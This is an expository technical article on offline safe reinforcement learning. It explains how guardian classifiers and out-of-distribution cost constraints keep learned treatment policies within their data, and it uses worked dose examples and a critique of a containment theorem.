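# Keeping learned policies within their training data: guardians, shields and out-of-distribution cost constraints

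## Learning from recorded data, and why unfamiliar situations are dangerous

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed set of records, without trying anything in the real world during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, acting, observing the result and adjusting. In many settings, its errors would be unacceptable. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of health care, where clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained program treat a patient and would rule out a half-trained one. Hospitals do, however, hold long records of past treatment. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a similar case in the crowded Singapore Strait, where a program cannot practise on real ships but historical traffic data exist.

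A program that learns only from recorded data cannot try out actions, so it cannot detect its own mistakes. One way to limit this danger is to keep the program to situations and actions that the records cover well. Explaining how this works, and how safe it can make a program, requires a few definitions.

### The decision problem

A state $s$ describes the situation when a decision is made, such as a patient's blood pressure and current dose. An action $a$ is what the decision-maker does in that state. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ and yields a reward $r(s,a)$, a number that scores the step. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The state-action pair, a state together with the action taken in it, matters most in what follows.

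The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V_r^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\,\bigr]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. Many methods also estimate $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on.

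The behaviour policy is whatever chose the actions in the records. In a hospital it is the clinicians, and usually nobody can write it down as a formula. The learner has only a list of transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The goal is to find a policy that does better than the behaviour policy, which requires doing something different. Levine and colleagues therefore describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions. Most machine learning tools are poor at this because their designers assumed that new cases would resemble the training cases.

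### Adding limits on cost

A treatment can work and still do harm along the way. The usual formal device for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) credits to a 1999 work by Altman. It keeps harms out of the reward and gives each its own cost function $c_j(s,a)$ and its own limit $\bar{c}_j$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c_j}^{\pi} \le \bar{c}_j \quad \text{for every } j$$

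Here $V_{c_j}^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted sum of cost $j$, calculated with the same formula as for reward. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies this form to treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The reward rises as a standard organ failure score falls, and the safety constraints concern blood oxygen saturation below 92 percent and urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour.

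These limits apply to the average cost across patients, so a limit of 0.5 permits a policy under which nine patients in ten incur no cost and the tenth incurs a cost of 5. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a stricter limit of zero. Since costs cannot be negative, a low cost for one patient then cannot offset a high cost for another.

In the offline setting, the true transition probabilities are unknown, so Yan and colleagues estimate them from the records, along with the rewards and costs where necessary, and solve the problem using those estimates. A policy that meets the limits in this calculation may therefore not meet them in practice.

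### Why estimates fail outside the data

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the central problem extrapolation error, which arises when a learner assigns unrealistic values to state-action pairs it has not seen. They trace it to several related causes. The simplest is missing data, since the estimate for a pair can be arbitrarily bad when there are no records near it. The second is thin data, since a few records of a random outcome give a distorted picture of its probabilities. The third is that training gives the most weight to pairs that are common in the records, while the new policy may depend on others.

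The mechanism is easiest to see in Q-learning, a standard method that improves its estimates step by step. For each recorded transition it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards a target:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The records contain the next state $s'$ but may not contain the action $a'$ that attains the maximum, in which case the target includes an estimate that no observation has tested. Any error in that estimate can then spread to earlier state-action pairs. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) shows that the error in a pair's estimate is at most the new error from the current round plus $\gamma$ times the largest expected error among the actions that could follow. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 100 at one unseen pair can add 99 to the error of the pair before it and about 98 to the one before that.

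Taking the maximum keeps these errors from cancelling out, even if they are as often too low as too high. Suppose that ten actions are all truly worth zero, and that each estimate is off by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.5. With a hundred actions, it averages about 2.5. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore largely means choosing the one with the largest overestimate, and the problem grows with the number of actions. Similarly, a search for policies that meet a cost limit favours those whose costs are underestimated.

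Overestimating an action does limited damage during ordinary trial and error, because the program tries the action, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues grant that overestimation can even help there, because it leads the program to explore. A program learning offline can't try the action, so it never gets the result that would correct its estimate.

They trained a standard algorithm to control a simulated hopping robot using only recorded data. In one test, two copies of the algorithm learned from the same stream of experience, which only one of them had generated, and the other did worse in every trial. In another test, the algorithm learned from a million steps recorded from an expert, but it soon abandoned the expert's actions for others whose value it overestimated. More data does not reliably help. Kumar and colleagues found that on expert data for a simulated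 running robot, the learner's estimated values were hugely positive while its actual returns were negative, and larger datasets did not close the gap. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports that recorded actions had an average size of 0.6 to 0.8 of the possible maximum, whereas the actions with the highest estimated value were almost always at the very edge of the permitted range.

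A learner that ignores the limits of its data does not always fail this way. Levine and colleagues cite a robot that learned to grasp objects well from about 500,000 logged attempts with ordinary Q-learning, although further practice still improved it considerably. Without trials, however, it is hard to tell whether a policy learned this way will work.

Methods that first fit a model of the environment and then plan inside it have a similar problem. He (2023), in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the model cannot be corrected through exploration, and according to *RENEW* (2026), a policy that plans in such a model ends up exploiting exactly its unreliable transitions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two transition models exploitable if some policy scores higher than another under one model but lower under the other. It proves that,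 across the set of all policies whose choices may vary with time, this happens for every pair of models, apart from pairs that agree on every comparison and degenerate models in which all policies score the same. The theorem establishes that a misleading comparison exists. It does not quantify the loss, and a particular optimiser may never encounter such a comparison. Still, it is a reason to distrust a search over every conceivable policy in an imperfect model.

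The danger grows with the length of the task. Levine and colleagues consider a learner that only copies the optimal action marked for each recorded state, and that errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on such states. Over $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its number of mistakes grows with $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner could collect marked examples in the states that its own policy reaches, the bound would grow only with $H\epsilon$. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, $H^2\epsilon$ is 10 and $H\epsilon$ is 0.1. The bounds differ because a single mistake can lead the copying learner to a state unlike any in the records, where the error rate no longer holds and it can keep making mistakes until the end.

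### Support and the in-distribution region

A state-action pair can be "outside the data" by lying outside either the support or the in-distribution region. The support is the set of pairs that can occur under the process that produced the data, though some of them may be missing from the records by chance. The in-distribution region is smaller and contains only the pairs that the data cover well enough to rely on, in practice those above a chosen density or number of records. All other pairs are out-of-distribution (OOD), including very rare pairs in the support.

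A few records of a treatment are weak evidence that it is safe. If the treatment harms one patient in ten, a single record will show no harm 90 percent of the time, and ten records will all show no harm about 35 percent of the time. Coverage has no natural threshold at which it becomes sufficient, so someone has to choose one.

Papers draw the boundary of the training distribution in different places, and often call what lies inside it the "support". *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines the behavioural support of a state as the actions whose recorded frequency in that state exceeds a small threshold. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) instead applies a threshold to state-action pairs, keeping only those whose estimated density is at least $b$,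 and "in-distribution" is used in that sense here. Yan and colleagues assume that the density stays above a fixed minimum everywhere in their in-distribution region. They call this a strong assumption in general, but argue that an offline learner should avoid very improbable pairs anyway.

Theorists often measure coverage with a ratio. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) divides how often an optimal policy visits a state-action pair by how often the pair appears in the data, and assumes a known upper bound on this ratio. A pair that makes up a tenth of the policy's visits and a hundred-thousandth of the data has a ratio of 10,000. The pair is in the data's support, but learning about it from that data would take a very large number of records.

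An out-of-distribution action is not necessarily bad. Ni and colleagues argue that such actions are unresolved, and that a policy that will continue learning after deployment should keep some of them available. Their argument depends on that later learning. They acknowledge that caution about the unknown remains the field's dominant principle for policies deployed without further learning.

### A dose example

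In an invented example, a hospital has records of 10,000 episodes, each with ten dose decisions. Every patient starts at dose level 0. At each decision, the clinician raises the dose by one level with probability 0.4 or holds it with probability 0.6. The state is the current dose level, and the only actions are "raise" and "hold". A state-action pair counts as in-distribution if it has at least 10 records.

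To be at level 8 when a decision falls due, a patient needs eight raises behind them. There are two ways to manage this. Either the first eight decisions were all raises, which puts the patient at level 8 for the ninth decision, or eight of the first nine were, which puts the patient there for the tenth. The expected number of visits per episode is the sum of the two probabilities:

$$0.4^8 + 9 \times 0.4^8 \times 0.6 \approx 0.00066 + 0.00354 = 0.0042$$

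That makes about 42 decisions at level 8 over 10,000 episodes. Reaching level 9 requires nine raises in a row, which has probability $0.4^9 \approx 0.00026$, so we expect about 2.6 decisions there over the same episodes. Splitting each total 40 to 60 gives the expected records. The level 7 figures, calculated the same way, are for comparison.

| Dose level | Expected decisions | Expected raises | Expected holds |
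|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 307 | 123 | 184 |
| 8 | 42 | 17 | 25 |
| 9 | 2.6 | 1 | 1.6 |

Counts from a real set of 10,000 episodes would vary around these figures. For example, the number of raises at level 8 would fall below ten in about 3% of such sets. By the expected counts, both pairs at level 8 are in-distribution, and both pairs at level 9 are in the support but out-of-distribution. A patient can reach level 10 only with the tenth and last raise, so no decision is made there and any pair at that level is outside the support.

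### The safety argument

If estimates are trustworthy only where the data are plentiful, an obvious remedy is to find that region and keep the policy inside it. Yan and colleagues do this during training, before the policy meets a single patient, whereas a run-time shield checks each action as the system operates. They state a formal result for each step of the reasoning, which in outline runs as follows:

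1. A classifier, which they call a guardian, finds the region of state-action pairs where the data are reliable.
2. A constraint on the policy's expected visits outside that region, the OOD cost, keeps the policy within it.
3. Within the region, the learned model's predictions are accurate.
4. A policy that the model predicts to be safe is therefore safe in reality.

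## How a classifier learns which state-action pairs the data support

The guardian has to separate state-action pairs that the data cover well from the rest. Researchers define "cover well" in at least four ways, and a pair can be well covered under one definition but not another.

### Four meanings of "covered"

The simplest definition is a minimum count, as in the dose example, where a pair needed at least 10 records. An advantage of a count is that the minimum can be calculated for a specific purpose. A hospital needs 29 records of a treatment to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one patient in ten, and 299 records if the harm affects one in a hundred.

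Counting state-action pairs only works if pairs repeat, and precise measurements hardly ever do. The usual solution is to sort the measurements into bins, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Yan and colleagues describe a sepsis patient by 13 features and a treatment by two numbers, the volume of fluid and the dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Three of these 15 variables are yes-or-no, such as whether the patient is a readmission. With only three bins for each of the other 12, there are about 4.25 million possible combinations. The dataset has 18,923 intensive care stays of at most 20 time steps each, or at most 378,460 records, so more than nine in ten combinations must have no records.

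A density estimate avoids bins by smoothing. The kernel density estimate places a small bump, usually bell-shaped, on every recorded pair and averages the bumps:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{N h^{k}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a state-action pair written as a list of $k$ numbers, $N$ is the number of records, $K$ is the shape of the bump, and the bandwidth $h$ is its width. A pair counts as covered if its estimated density exceeds a threshold. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for a program that turns down a heart pump as the patient recovers.

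Smoothing can hide how thin the data are. Suppose the 15 numbers in each sepsis record were independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The density would be highest for a patient who is average in every respect and receives an average dose. Of the 378,460 records, the expected number within a distance of 1 from that point is about 0.1. Correlations between real measurements reduce this problem, but with this many dimensions a high density estimate may still rest on distant records.

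Another approach measures the distance from a pair to its nearest recorded neighbours. If it relies on only one neighbour, a single odd record, perhaps a typing error, makes everything around it look covered. Tumay and colleagues warn that this can introduce bias, and they prefer a density for that reason. Requiring the tenth-nearest record to be close would also help, and is similar to requiring a minimum number of nearby records.

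Finally, a researcher can train several models of the environment on the same data and compare their predictions. The predictions should agree where data are plentiful and usually differ where there are none.

These definitions give different results when outcomes are noisy. For example, one treatment might have 1,000 records, with a standard deviation of 20 in the change in blood pressure, while another has 4 records and a standard deviation of 1. Models trained on different samples of these sizes will typically differ in their estimates of the average change by about the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of records.

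| Measure | 1,000 records, noisy outcome | 4 records, steady outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count of 10 | Covered | Not covered |
| Density, for regions of equal size | High | 250 times lower |
| Distance to the nearest record | Short | Short |
| Disagreement between models about the average | About 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Spread of outcomes that one model predicts | 20 | 1 |

The noisy treatment is far better covered by count and density, but the models disagree about both treatments to nearly the same extent, and the predicted spread makes the noisy one look 20 times worse. Tumay and colleagues argue that offline methods such as MOPO and MOReL, which judge reliability by the uncertainty of learned models, confuse noise with missing data and so restrict a policy even where the data support it well. The problem is acute for heart pumps because patients also receive drugs and surgery that are missing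 from the learning program's data, which makes the outcomes look random.

The criticism applies most strongly to the predicted spread, which stays at 20 no matter how many records are added. The models' disagreement about the average shrinks with more records, and 0.6 is a fair indication of how far off the predicted average might be. But agreement can also mislead. If five models all fit a straight line to precise data on doses from 0 to 5, they will agree closely about a dose of 20, even if the real response levels off at 8.

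### A polynomial drawn around the data

Yan and colleagues want to prove things about their guardian, so they give it an explicit mathematical form. They start by listing all the products of the numbers in $x$ up to some degree $d$. For two numbers and $d = 2$, the list $e(x)$ is $1,\, x_1,\, x_2,\, x_1^2,\, x_1x_2,\, x_2^2$. They combine these into a single polynomial:

$$q(x) = e(x)^{\top} P\, e(x)$$

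The matrix $P$ holds the adjustable coefficients. It must be positive semidefinite, which makes $q$ a sum of squares and therefore never negative. The classifier accepts a pair when $q(x) \le 1$ and rejects it otherwise.

When the input is a single number and $d = 1$, the accepted set is an interval. For example, $q(x) = ((x-5)/3)^2$ accepts values from 2 to 8. For inputs with more numbers, $d = 1$ gives an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an oval. Higher degrees can produce curved shapes and separate pieces. With $d = 2$, the polynomial $q(x) = ((x^2-4)/3)^2$ accepts values from 1 to about 2.65 and from about −2.65 to −1, and rejects the gap between them.

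Training chooses $P$ by solving this problem:

$$\min_{P}\; \log\det P^{-1} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[q(x_i) > 1\right] \le \alpha_c$$

Minimising the objective shrinks the accepted set. For ellipsoids, this gives exactly the smallest volume, while for higher degrees the objective is a proxy for volume. The condition stops the set from shrinking to nothing by allowing at most a share $\alpha_c$ of the recorded pairs to fall outside it. With 10,000 records and $\alpha_c = 0.05$, the set may leave out up to 500. Leaving out an isolated record usually reduces the volume more than leaving out one in a dense area, so the boundary tends to exclude sparse areas, as a guardian should.

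The training problem grows quickly with $d$. With 15 numbers, $d = 2$ gives 136 products and 9,316 separate coefficients in $P$, and $d = 3$ gives 816 products and 333,336 coefficients. Yan and colleagues report that the computation becomes difficult on large datasets, for instance above fifty thousand pairs, so they used a kernel density estimate in their experiments instead.

### The density estimate and its threshold

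After estimating the density, Yan and colleagues only need to find the threshold below which the guardian rejects a pair. They fix the share $\alpha$ of recorded pairs that it should reject and search for the threshold that achieves it. They start with one threshold that rejects too few records and one that rejects too many, then try the midpoint. If the midpoint rejects too many, it becomes the new upper limit. Otherwise, it becomes the new lower limit. Each round halves the range, so 20 rounds narrow it by a factor of about a million. Sorting the records by density and taking the value a fraction $\alpha$ of the way up would give the same answer.

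The bandwidth matters at least as much as the threshold. In 15 dimensions, halving it divides the volume each bump covers by $2^{15}$, or 32,768. If the bumps are too narrow, the estimate treats almost nothing beyond the recorded points as supported, and if they are too wide, it also counts gaps in the data as supported.

The threshold is also flawed because it is calculated from the same records used to build the density estimate. Each record sits at the peak of its own bump, where a new pair almost never lands. With a bell-shaped bump, a neighbour one bandwidth away in each of the 15 dimensions adds only $e^{-7.5}$, or about 1/1,800, as much density as the record's own bump. Recorded pairs therefore look denser than fresh pairs from the same hospital would, so the guardian will reject more than a share $\alpha$ of the fresh ones, which makes it more cautious than intended. Leaving out each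 record's own bump when measuring its density would remove the flaw.

A more basic problem is that a percentage threshold does not depend on how much data there is. The invented dose example shows this, using each pair's frequency in place of a density. A guardian that may reject up to 5 percent of the 100,000 recorded decisions, starting with the rarest pairs, rejects every pair at dose level 6 or above. It also rejects "raise" at level 5, although that pair has about 1,660 records. If the hospital had only ten episodes instead of 10,000, the same rule would, on the expected counts, reject the same pairs and accept "hold" at level 5 with only two or three records. A minimum of 10 records per pair would instead accept "raise" at level 5 in the larger dataset and reject "hold" at level 5 in the smaller one.

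Setting the threshold as a percentage identifies pairs that are rare compared with the rest of the data. Someone still has to check whether the accepted pairs have enough records to support a reliable estimate. Tumay and colleagues also set their threshold as a percentile, but they keep a graded score, which is how far the logarithm of a pair's density falls below the threshold. A pair just outside the boundary therefore counts for less than one far beyond it, and the exact position of the threshold matters somewhat less.

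### Classifiers trained on examples of harm

This kind of guardian is a one-class classifier because it learns only from examples of familiar state-action pairs. Other researchers train their classifiers on examples of both good and bad behaviour.

Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, label whole recorded trajectories as desirable or undesirable. A desirable trajectory keeps its total cost within the limit and ranks near the top for reward. An undesirable one either exceeds the limit or stays within it but ranks near the bottom for reward. The classifier scores a trajectory by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy than under a policy that imitates the records, so training the classifier to separate the two groups also trains the new policy. Judging whole trajectories captures harms that build up over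 many steps, which a limit on each step can miss.

In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) score each state-action pair by the largest discounted cost expected over a fixed number of future steps, so a pair that is harmless now but leads into danger gets a bad score. They also train a generative model to produce new pairs, both by direct sampling and by adding small disturbances. A classifier then picks out the new pairs that are unsafe or out-of-distribution.

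A one-class guardian is trained to recognize familiar actions, whereas a classifier trained on harm learns to recognize harmful ones. If doctors have given a drug to thousands of patients and it harmed a fifth of them, the guardian accepts it as familiar, but the classifier should reject it. Yan and colleagues use separate cost limits to handle that kind of danger. For a drug nobody has given, the one-class guardian is safer, because a classifier that has learned only "harmful" and "harmless" has to put the drug into one of those classes, with no basis in its training for the choice.

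*Position*, a critique of popular methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, illustrates this point with a classifier that tells cats from dogs. The classifier may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other. *Position* argues that there is no simple fix, because training only on familiar classes doesn't teach a classifier to recognise anything else. Tao and colleagues' generated examples partly address this problem, but they represent only the kinds of unfamiliar pair that their generator produces.

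### Testing the containment theorem

Yan and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns the polynomial classifier. It is meant to guarantee that the accepted set $\hat{U}$ lies entirely inside the true in-distribution region $U_{id}$. In the preprint of May 2025, it states that for any $\alpha > 0$ and any $\alpha_c > \alpha$ there is a polynomial degree for which

$$\Pr\left(\hat{U} \not\subset U_{id}\right) \le \exp\left(-2N^2(\alpha_c - \alpha)\right)$$

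The ideal set is the smallest one that leaves out at most a share $\alpha$ of the true distribution. The learned set may leave out a slightly larger share $\alpha_c$ of the sample, to allow for chance variation in the records.

This formula understates how much data is needed. With a gap of 0.01, it implies that 13 records are enough to push the probability of failure below 5 percent. But 13 points in a 15-dimensional space all lie in a flat slice with no volume, so the smallest-volume set around them isn't a usable region.

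The proof in the appendix of the same preprint arrives at something else:

$$\exp\left(-2N(\alpha_c - \alpha)^2\right)$$

Here the gap is squared, whereas the theorem squares $N$. With the same gap and the same 5 percent, the number of records required rises from 13 to 14,979. A corollary about how long a policy stays in-distribution repeats the theorem's error.

The proof requires fifteen thousand records, and Yan and colleagues train on up to 227,000 state-action pairs, 60 percent of their data. However, the proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, and successive records of the same patient are not independent. The training pairs come from about 11,350 hospital stays. If each stay counts as one sample, the bound on the probability of failure is about 10 percent, twice the 5 percent target.

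Correcting the formula still leaves the theorem unproven, because the formula bounds the probability of a different event. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the ideal set will probably satisfy the coverage condition on the sample too. When it does, the ideal set is a candidate in the training problem, and the learned set can't be larger because it is the smallest candidate. The proof's conclusion, that the learned set lies inside the ideal set, does not follow from their sizes. For example, the interval from 4 to 6 is shorter than the interval from 0 to 3 but lies entirely outside it.

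The proof also has to show that the ideal set lies inside the in-distribution region, so it needs to rule out any part of the ideal set outside that region. It instead argues that the part of the region outside the ideal set has no volume, which can't be true because the proof assumes that the ideal set leaves out a share $\alpha$ of the data. A similar argument does work in principle for the part of the ideal set outside the region, because trimming that part would make the set smaller without losing any data, so the smallest set can't include it. But this holds only if the polynomial is flexible enough to follow the trimmed boundary.

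Suppose, for example, that half of all patients receive a dose between 0 and 1 and the other half receive a dose between 9 and 10, with the doses spread evenly within each range. With $d = 1$, the classifier can only accept a single interval. The shortest interval that holds 95 percent of the doses is 9.9 units long, and 8 of those units contain no recorded doses. About 81 percent of the accepted range is therefore unsupported, and collecting more records of the same kind would not change that. Raising $d$ to 2 lets the classifier leave out the gap.

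Plotting the data reveals the gap when there is only one dose, but not when there are 15 numbers. The theorem guarantees only that some sufficient degree exists, and the sampling result in the appendix relies on the assumption that the degree and $\alpha$ are "appropriately tuned". Checking that assumption would require already knowing the true in-distribution region.

The theorem also doesn't cover the density estimate that Yan and colleagues ran. Their experiments may show that the estimate works, but it has no proof of containment, not even a flawed one.

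In their conference slides, Yan and colleagues make a still stronger claim, that the classifier learns a "probabilistic control-invariant set", a region in which suitable actions can keep the system with high probability. But the polynomial and the density estimate are both fitted only to the recorded state-action pairs, not to the states that follow them. A pair can therefore pass the test even if every patient who receives that action in that state moves on to a state the data do not cover.

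### The error that the records cannot reveal

A guardian can wrongly reject a pair that the data cover well, which removes an option from the policy, possibly the best one. It can also wrongly accept a pair that the data do not support, and the optimiser can then rely on an estimate that no observation has tested. Lowering the threshold reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances.

Researchers can measure only false rejection with the available data. They can set aside a fifth of the records, train the guardian on the rest and count how many of the held-out records it rejects. This test can't reveal much about false acceptance, because the held-out records come from the same clinicians and patients and so contain almost no out-of-distribution pairs. A guardian that accepted every conceivable pair would get a perfect score. The coverage condition in Yan and colleagues' training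 problem has the same limitation, since $\alpha_c$ caps the share of recorded pairs that the guardian rejects. Only the pressure to keep the set of accepted pairs small limits false acceptance.

Even a guardian that is very good at spotting unfamiliar pairs can let through enough of them to mislead the policy. Suppose there are 10,000 out-of-distribution actions and the guardian rejects 99.9 percent of them, which leaves ten. All ten are truly worth zero, but their estimates have the same random errors as in the earlier ten-action example (a standard deviation of 1). The in-distribution actions have accurate estimates, and the best of them is worth 1. There is then an 82 percent chance that at least one of the ten has a higher estimate than every in-distribution action, in which case an optimiser that picks the highest estimate will choose an action the guardian should have rejected.

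Average error is a poor guide here because the optimiser selects pairs with high estimates, and those estimates are most likely to be wrong for pairs the guardian accepted by mistake.

Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, offers a way to measure part of this gap. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) defines the boundary volume as the probability that an input lies within a small distance $r$ of a point where the classifier's output changes. If an adversary can move every input by up to $r$, the error rate is at most the ordinary error plus the boundary volume. A classifier with an ordinary error of 1 percent and 30 percent of its inputs near the boundary could be wrong up to 31 percent of the time.

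In high dimensions, inputs normally lie near a boundary. In a 15-dimensional ball, for example, 79 percent of the volume lies in the outermost tenth of the radius. The bound does not apply directly to a guardian, because an optimiser need not stay close to recorded pairs. If anything, this gives the optimiser more freedom than the opponent in the theorem.

A more demanding test would count the actual records near each of the accepted pairs that the finished policy visits most often. In the offline setting, researchers would have to predict those visits with the learned model, so the model's errors would affect the results, but the test would still cover the pairs the policy depends on.

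### What no detector can see

No classifier can detect a difference between patients that is missing from the records. For example, two heart pump patients may have identical readings, but only one takes a drug that was never recorded. If nearly every past patient took that drug, the patient without it is unlike most of the training data, yet a classifier cannot tell the two patients apart unless the records include the drug.

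Even when the measurements are complete, a guarantee needs some assumption about where the unfamiliar cases lie. In *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025) turn an ordinary image classifier into one that abstains when an image lies too far from its nearest training examples. They measure this distance in the network's internal representation, where they observe that familiar and unfamiliar images do not mix. Under what they call mild assumptions, they formally characterise the images to reject, and they test the method on standard collections of photographs. This separation is plausible for pictures of different objects but harder to assume for patients, because a dangerous combination of dose and blood pressure may differ only slightly from a routine one.

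Even for images, *Position* also criticises detectors that use a trained classifier's internal features, because the classifier learned those features to separate the familiar classes. A network that learned to tell cats from dogs may have discarded the information needed to recognise an aeroplane.

Yan and colleagues' density estimate works on the patient's measurements directly, so it avoids that problem, but it has to weight distance in every measurement equally. Suppose one variation on a recorded patient has the same state but a vasopressor dose three bandwidths from the recorded dose, and another has the same treatment but differs by one bandwidth in each of the 13 features. With a bell-shaped bump, the record contributes $e^{-4.5}$ of the bump's full height, about 1/90, to the density of the first pair, and $e^{-6.5}$, about 1/665, to the second. Based on this record alone, the guardian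 rates a highly unusual dose for a familiar patient as better supported than the usual dose for a slightly different patient.

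## Turning the classifier into a cost with a limit

A guardian's classifications affect a policy only once they are part of the optimisation problem. Yan and colleagues add them as another cost with a limit, alongside the costs that represent harm to the patient.

### The guarded problem

Yan and colleagues' method uses a reward $\hat r$, safety costs $\hat c_j$ and transition probabilities $\hat T$ estimated from the records. For sepsis, they only had to estimate the transitions, because fixed rules determine the reward and safety costs from the patient's state. Their transition model is a nearest-neighbour simulator. Given a state and a treatment, it finds the most similar past cases and predicts the next state from what happened to those patients.

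The classifier then becomes a cost. Let $\hat g(s,a)$ be 1 if the guardian rejects a pair and 0 if it accepts it. A policy's OOD cost is the expected discounted number of rejected pairs it visits:

$$V_{\hat g,\hat T}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, \hat g(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

A policy that never visits a rejected pair has an OOD cost of 0. One that visits nothing else has a cost of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. This cost gets its own limit, the OOD budget $\bar c_{\hat g}$, and the full problem is

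$$\max_{\pi}\; V_{\hat r,\hat T}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\hat g,\hat T}^{\pi} \le \bar c_{\hat g} \quad \text{and} \quad V_{\hat c_j,\hat T}^{\pi} \le \bar c_j \;\text{ for every } j$$

The last step is to solve this problem with a constrained optimiser. Yan and colleagues used constrained policy optimisation, but any algorithm for CMDPs would work, since the OOD cost has the same form as the other costs.

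The OOD budget has the same form as a limit on low blood oxygen. The oxygen limit rules out policies that the model predicts will cause harm, whereas the OOD budget rules out policies for which the model's predictions are unreliable, however good they look. Each limit must be met separately, so a high predicted reward can't make up for exceeding the OOD budget, whereas it could if visiting unfamiliar state-action pairs only lowered the reward.

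In the dose example, a policy that always raises makes its tenth and last decision at level 9, where the guardian rejects both actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its OOD cost is $0.99^9$, or about 0.91. A policy that raises eight times and then holds makes its last two decisions at level 8, where the guardian accepts both actions, so its OOD cost is 0. A budget of 0.05 rules out the first policy and allows the second.

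### How a constrained optimiser works

*CSPO*, a recent paper on constrained optimisers, sorts them into four families: *CSPO* (2026) lists primal-dual, augmented Lagrangian, penalty and trust-region methods. The oldest idea among them is the Lagrange multiplier, a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on each unit of cost. With only the OOD limit, the optimiser maximises

$$V_{\hat r}^{\pi} - \lambda\left(V_{\hat g}^{\pi} - \bar c_{\hat g}\right)$$

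For a fixed price, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which every rejected pair loses $\lambda$ from its reward. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the simplification requires reward and cost to have the same discount factor. A primal-dual method alternates between improving the policy at the current price and changing the price, which rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under:

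$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\left(V_{\hat g}^{\pi} - \bar c_{\hat g}\right)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ sets how fast the price moves.

Suppose the dose example has only two policies, and the model predicts a total reward of 10 for always raising and 8 for stopping at level 8. The optimiser chooses always raising while $\lambda$ is below $2/0.91$, or about 2.19. With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda$ starting at 0, $\lambda$ rises by about 0.86 a round and reaches 2.59 after three rounds. The optimiser then switches to stopping at level 8, which is 0.05 under budget, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.05 a round until the optimiser switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. In the long run, about 5.5 percent of the rounds produce the policy that always raises, and the average cost over all rounds is exactly 0.05. But anyone who stops training in a round that produces always raising gets a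 policy whose cost is about 18 times the budget.

Real policies change more gradually than this, but the multiplier can still adjust too slowly. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a learned multiplier, a four-legged robot kept roughly to the cost limit until about the 350th round of training. Then it learned to run, and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

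Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method Achiam and colleagues propose, calculates the price afresh at every step instead of adjusting an old one. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates three things: its cost $C$, the direction $u$ in which a change to the policy's parameters would most increase reward, and the direction $w$ in which it would most increase cost. It then looks for the best small change $x$:

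$$\max_{x}\; u^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad C + w^{\top}x \le \bar c \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^{\top}F x \le \delta$$

The matrix $F$ measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's choices, and $\delta$ caps that alteration because $u$ and $w$ are accurate only close to the current policy. If the policy's cost is 0.03 and the budget is 0.05, the step may add at most 0.02 to the predicted cost. If the cost is 0.08, the step must reduce it by at least 0.03.

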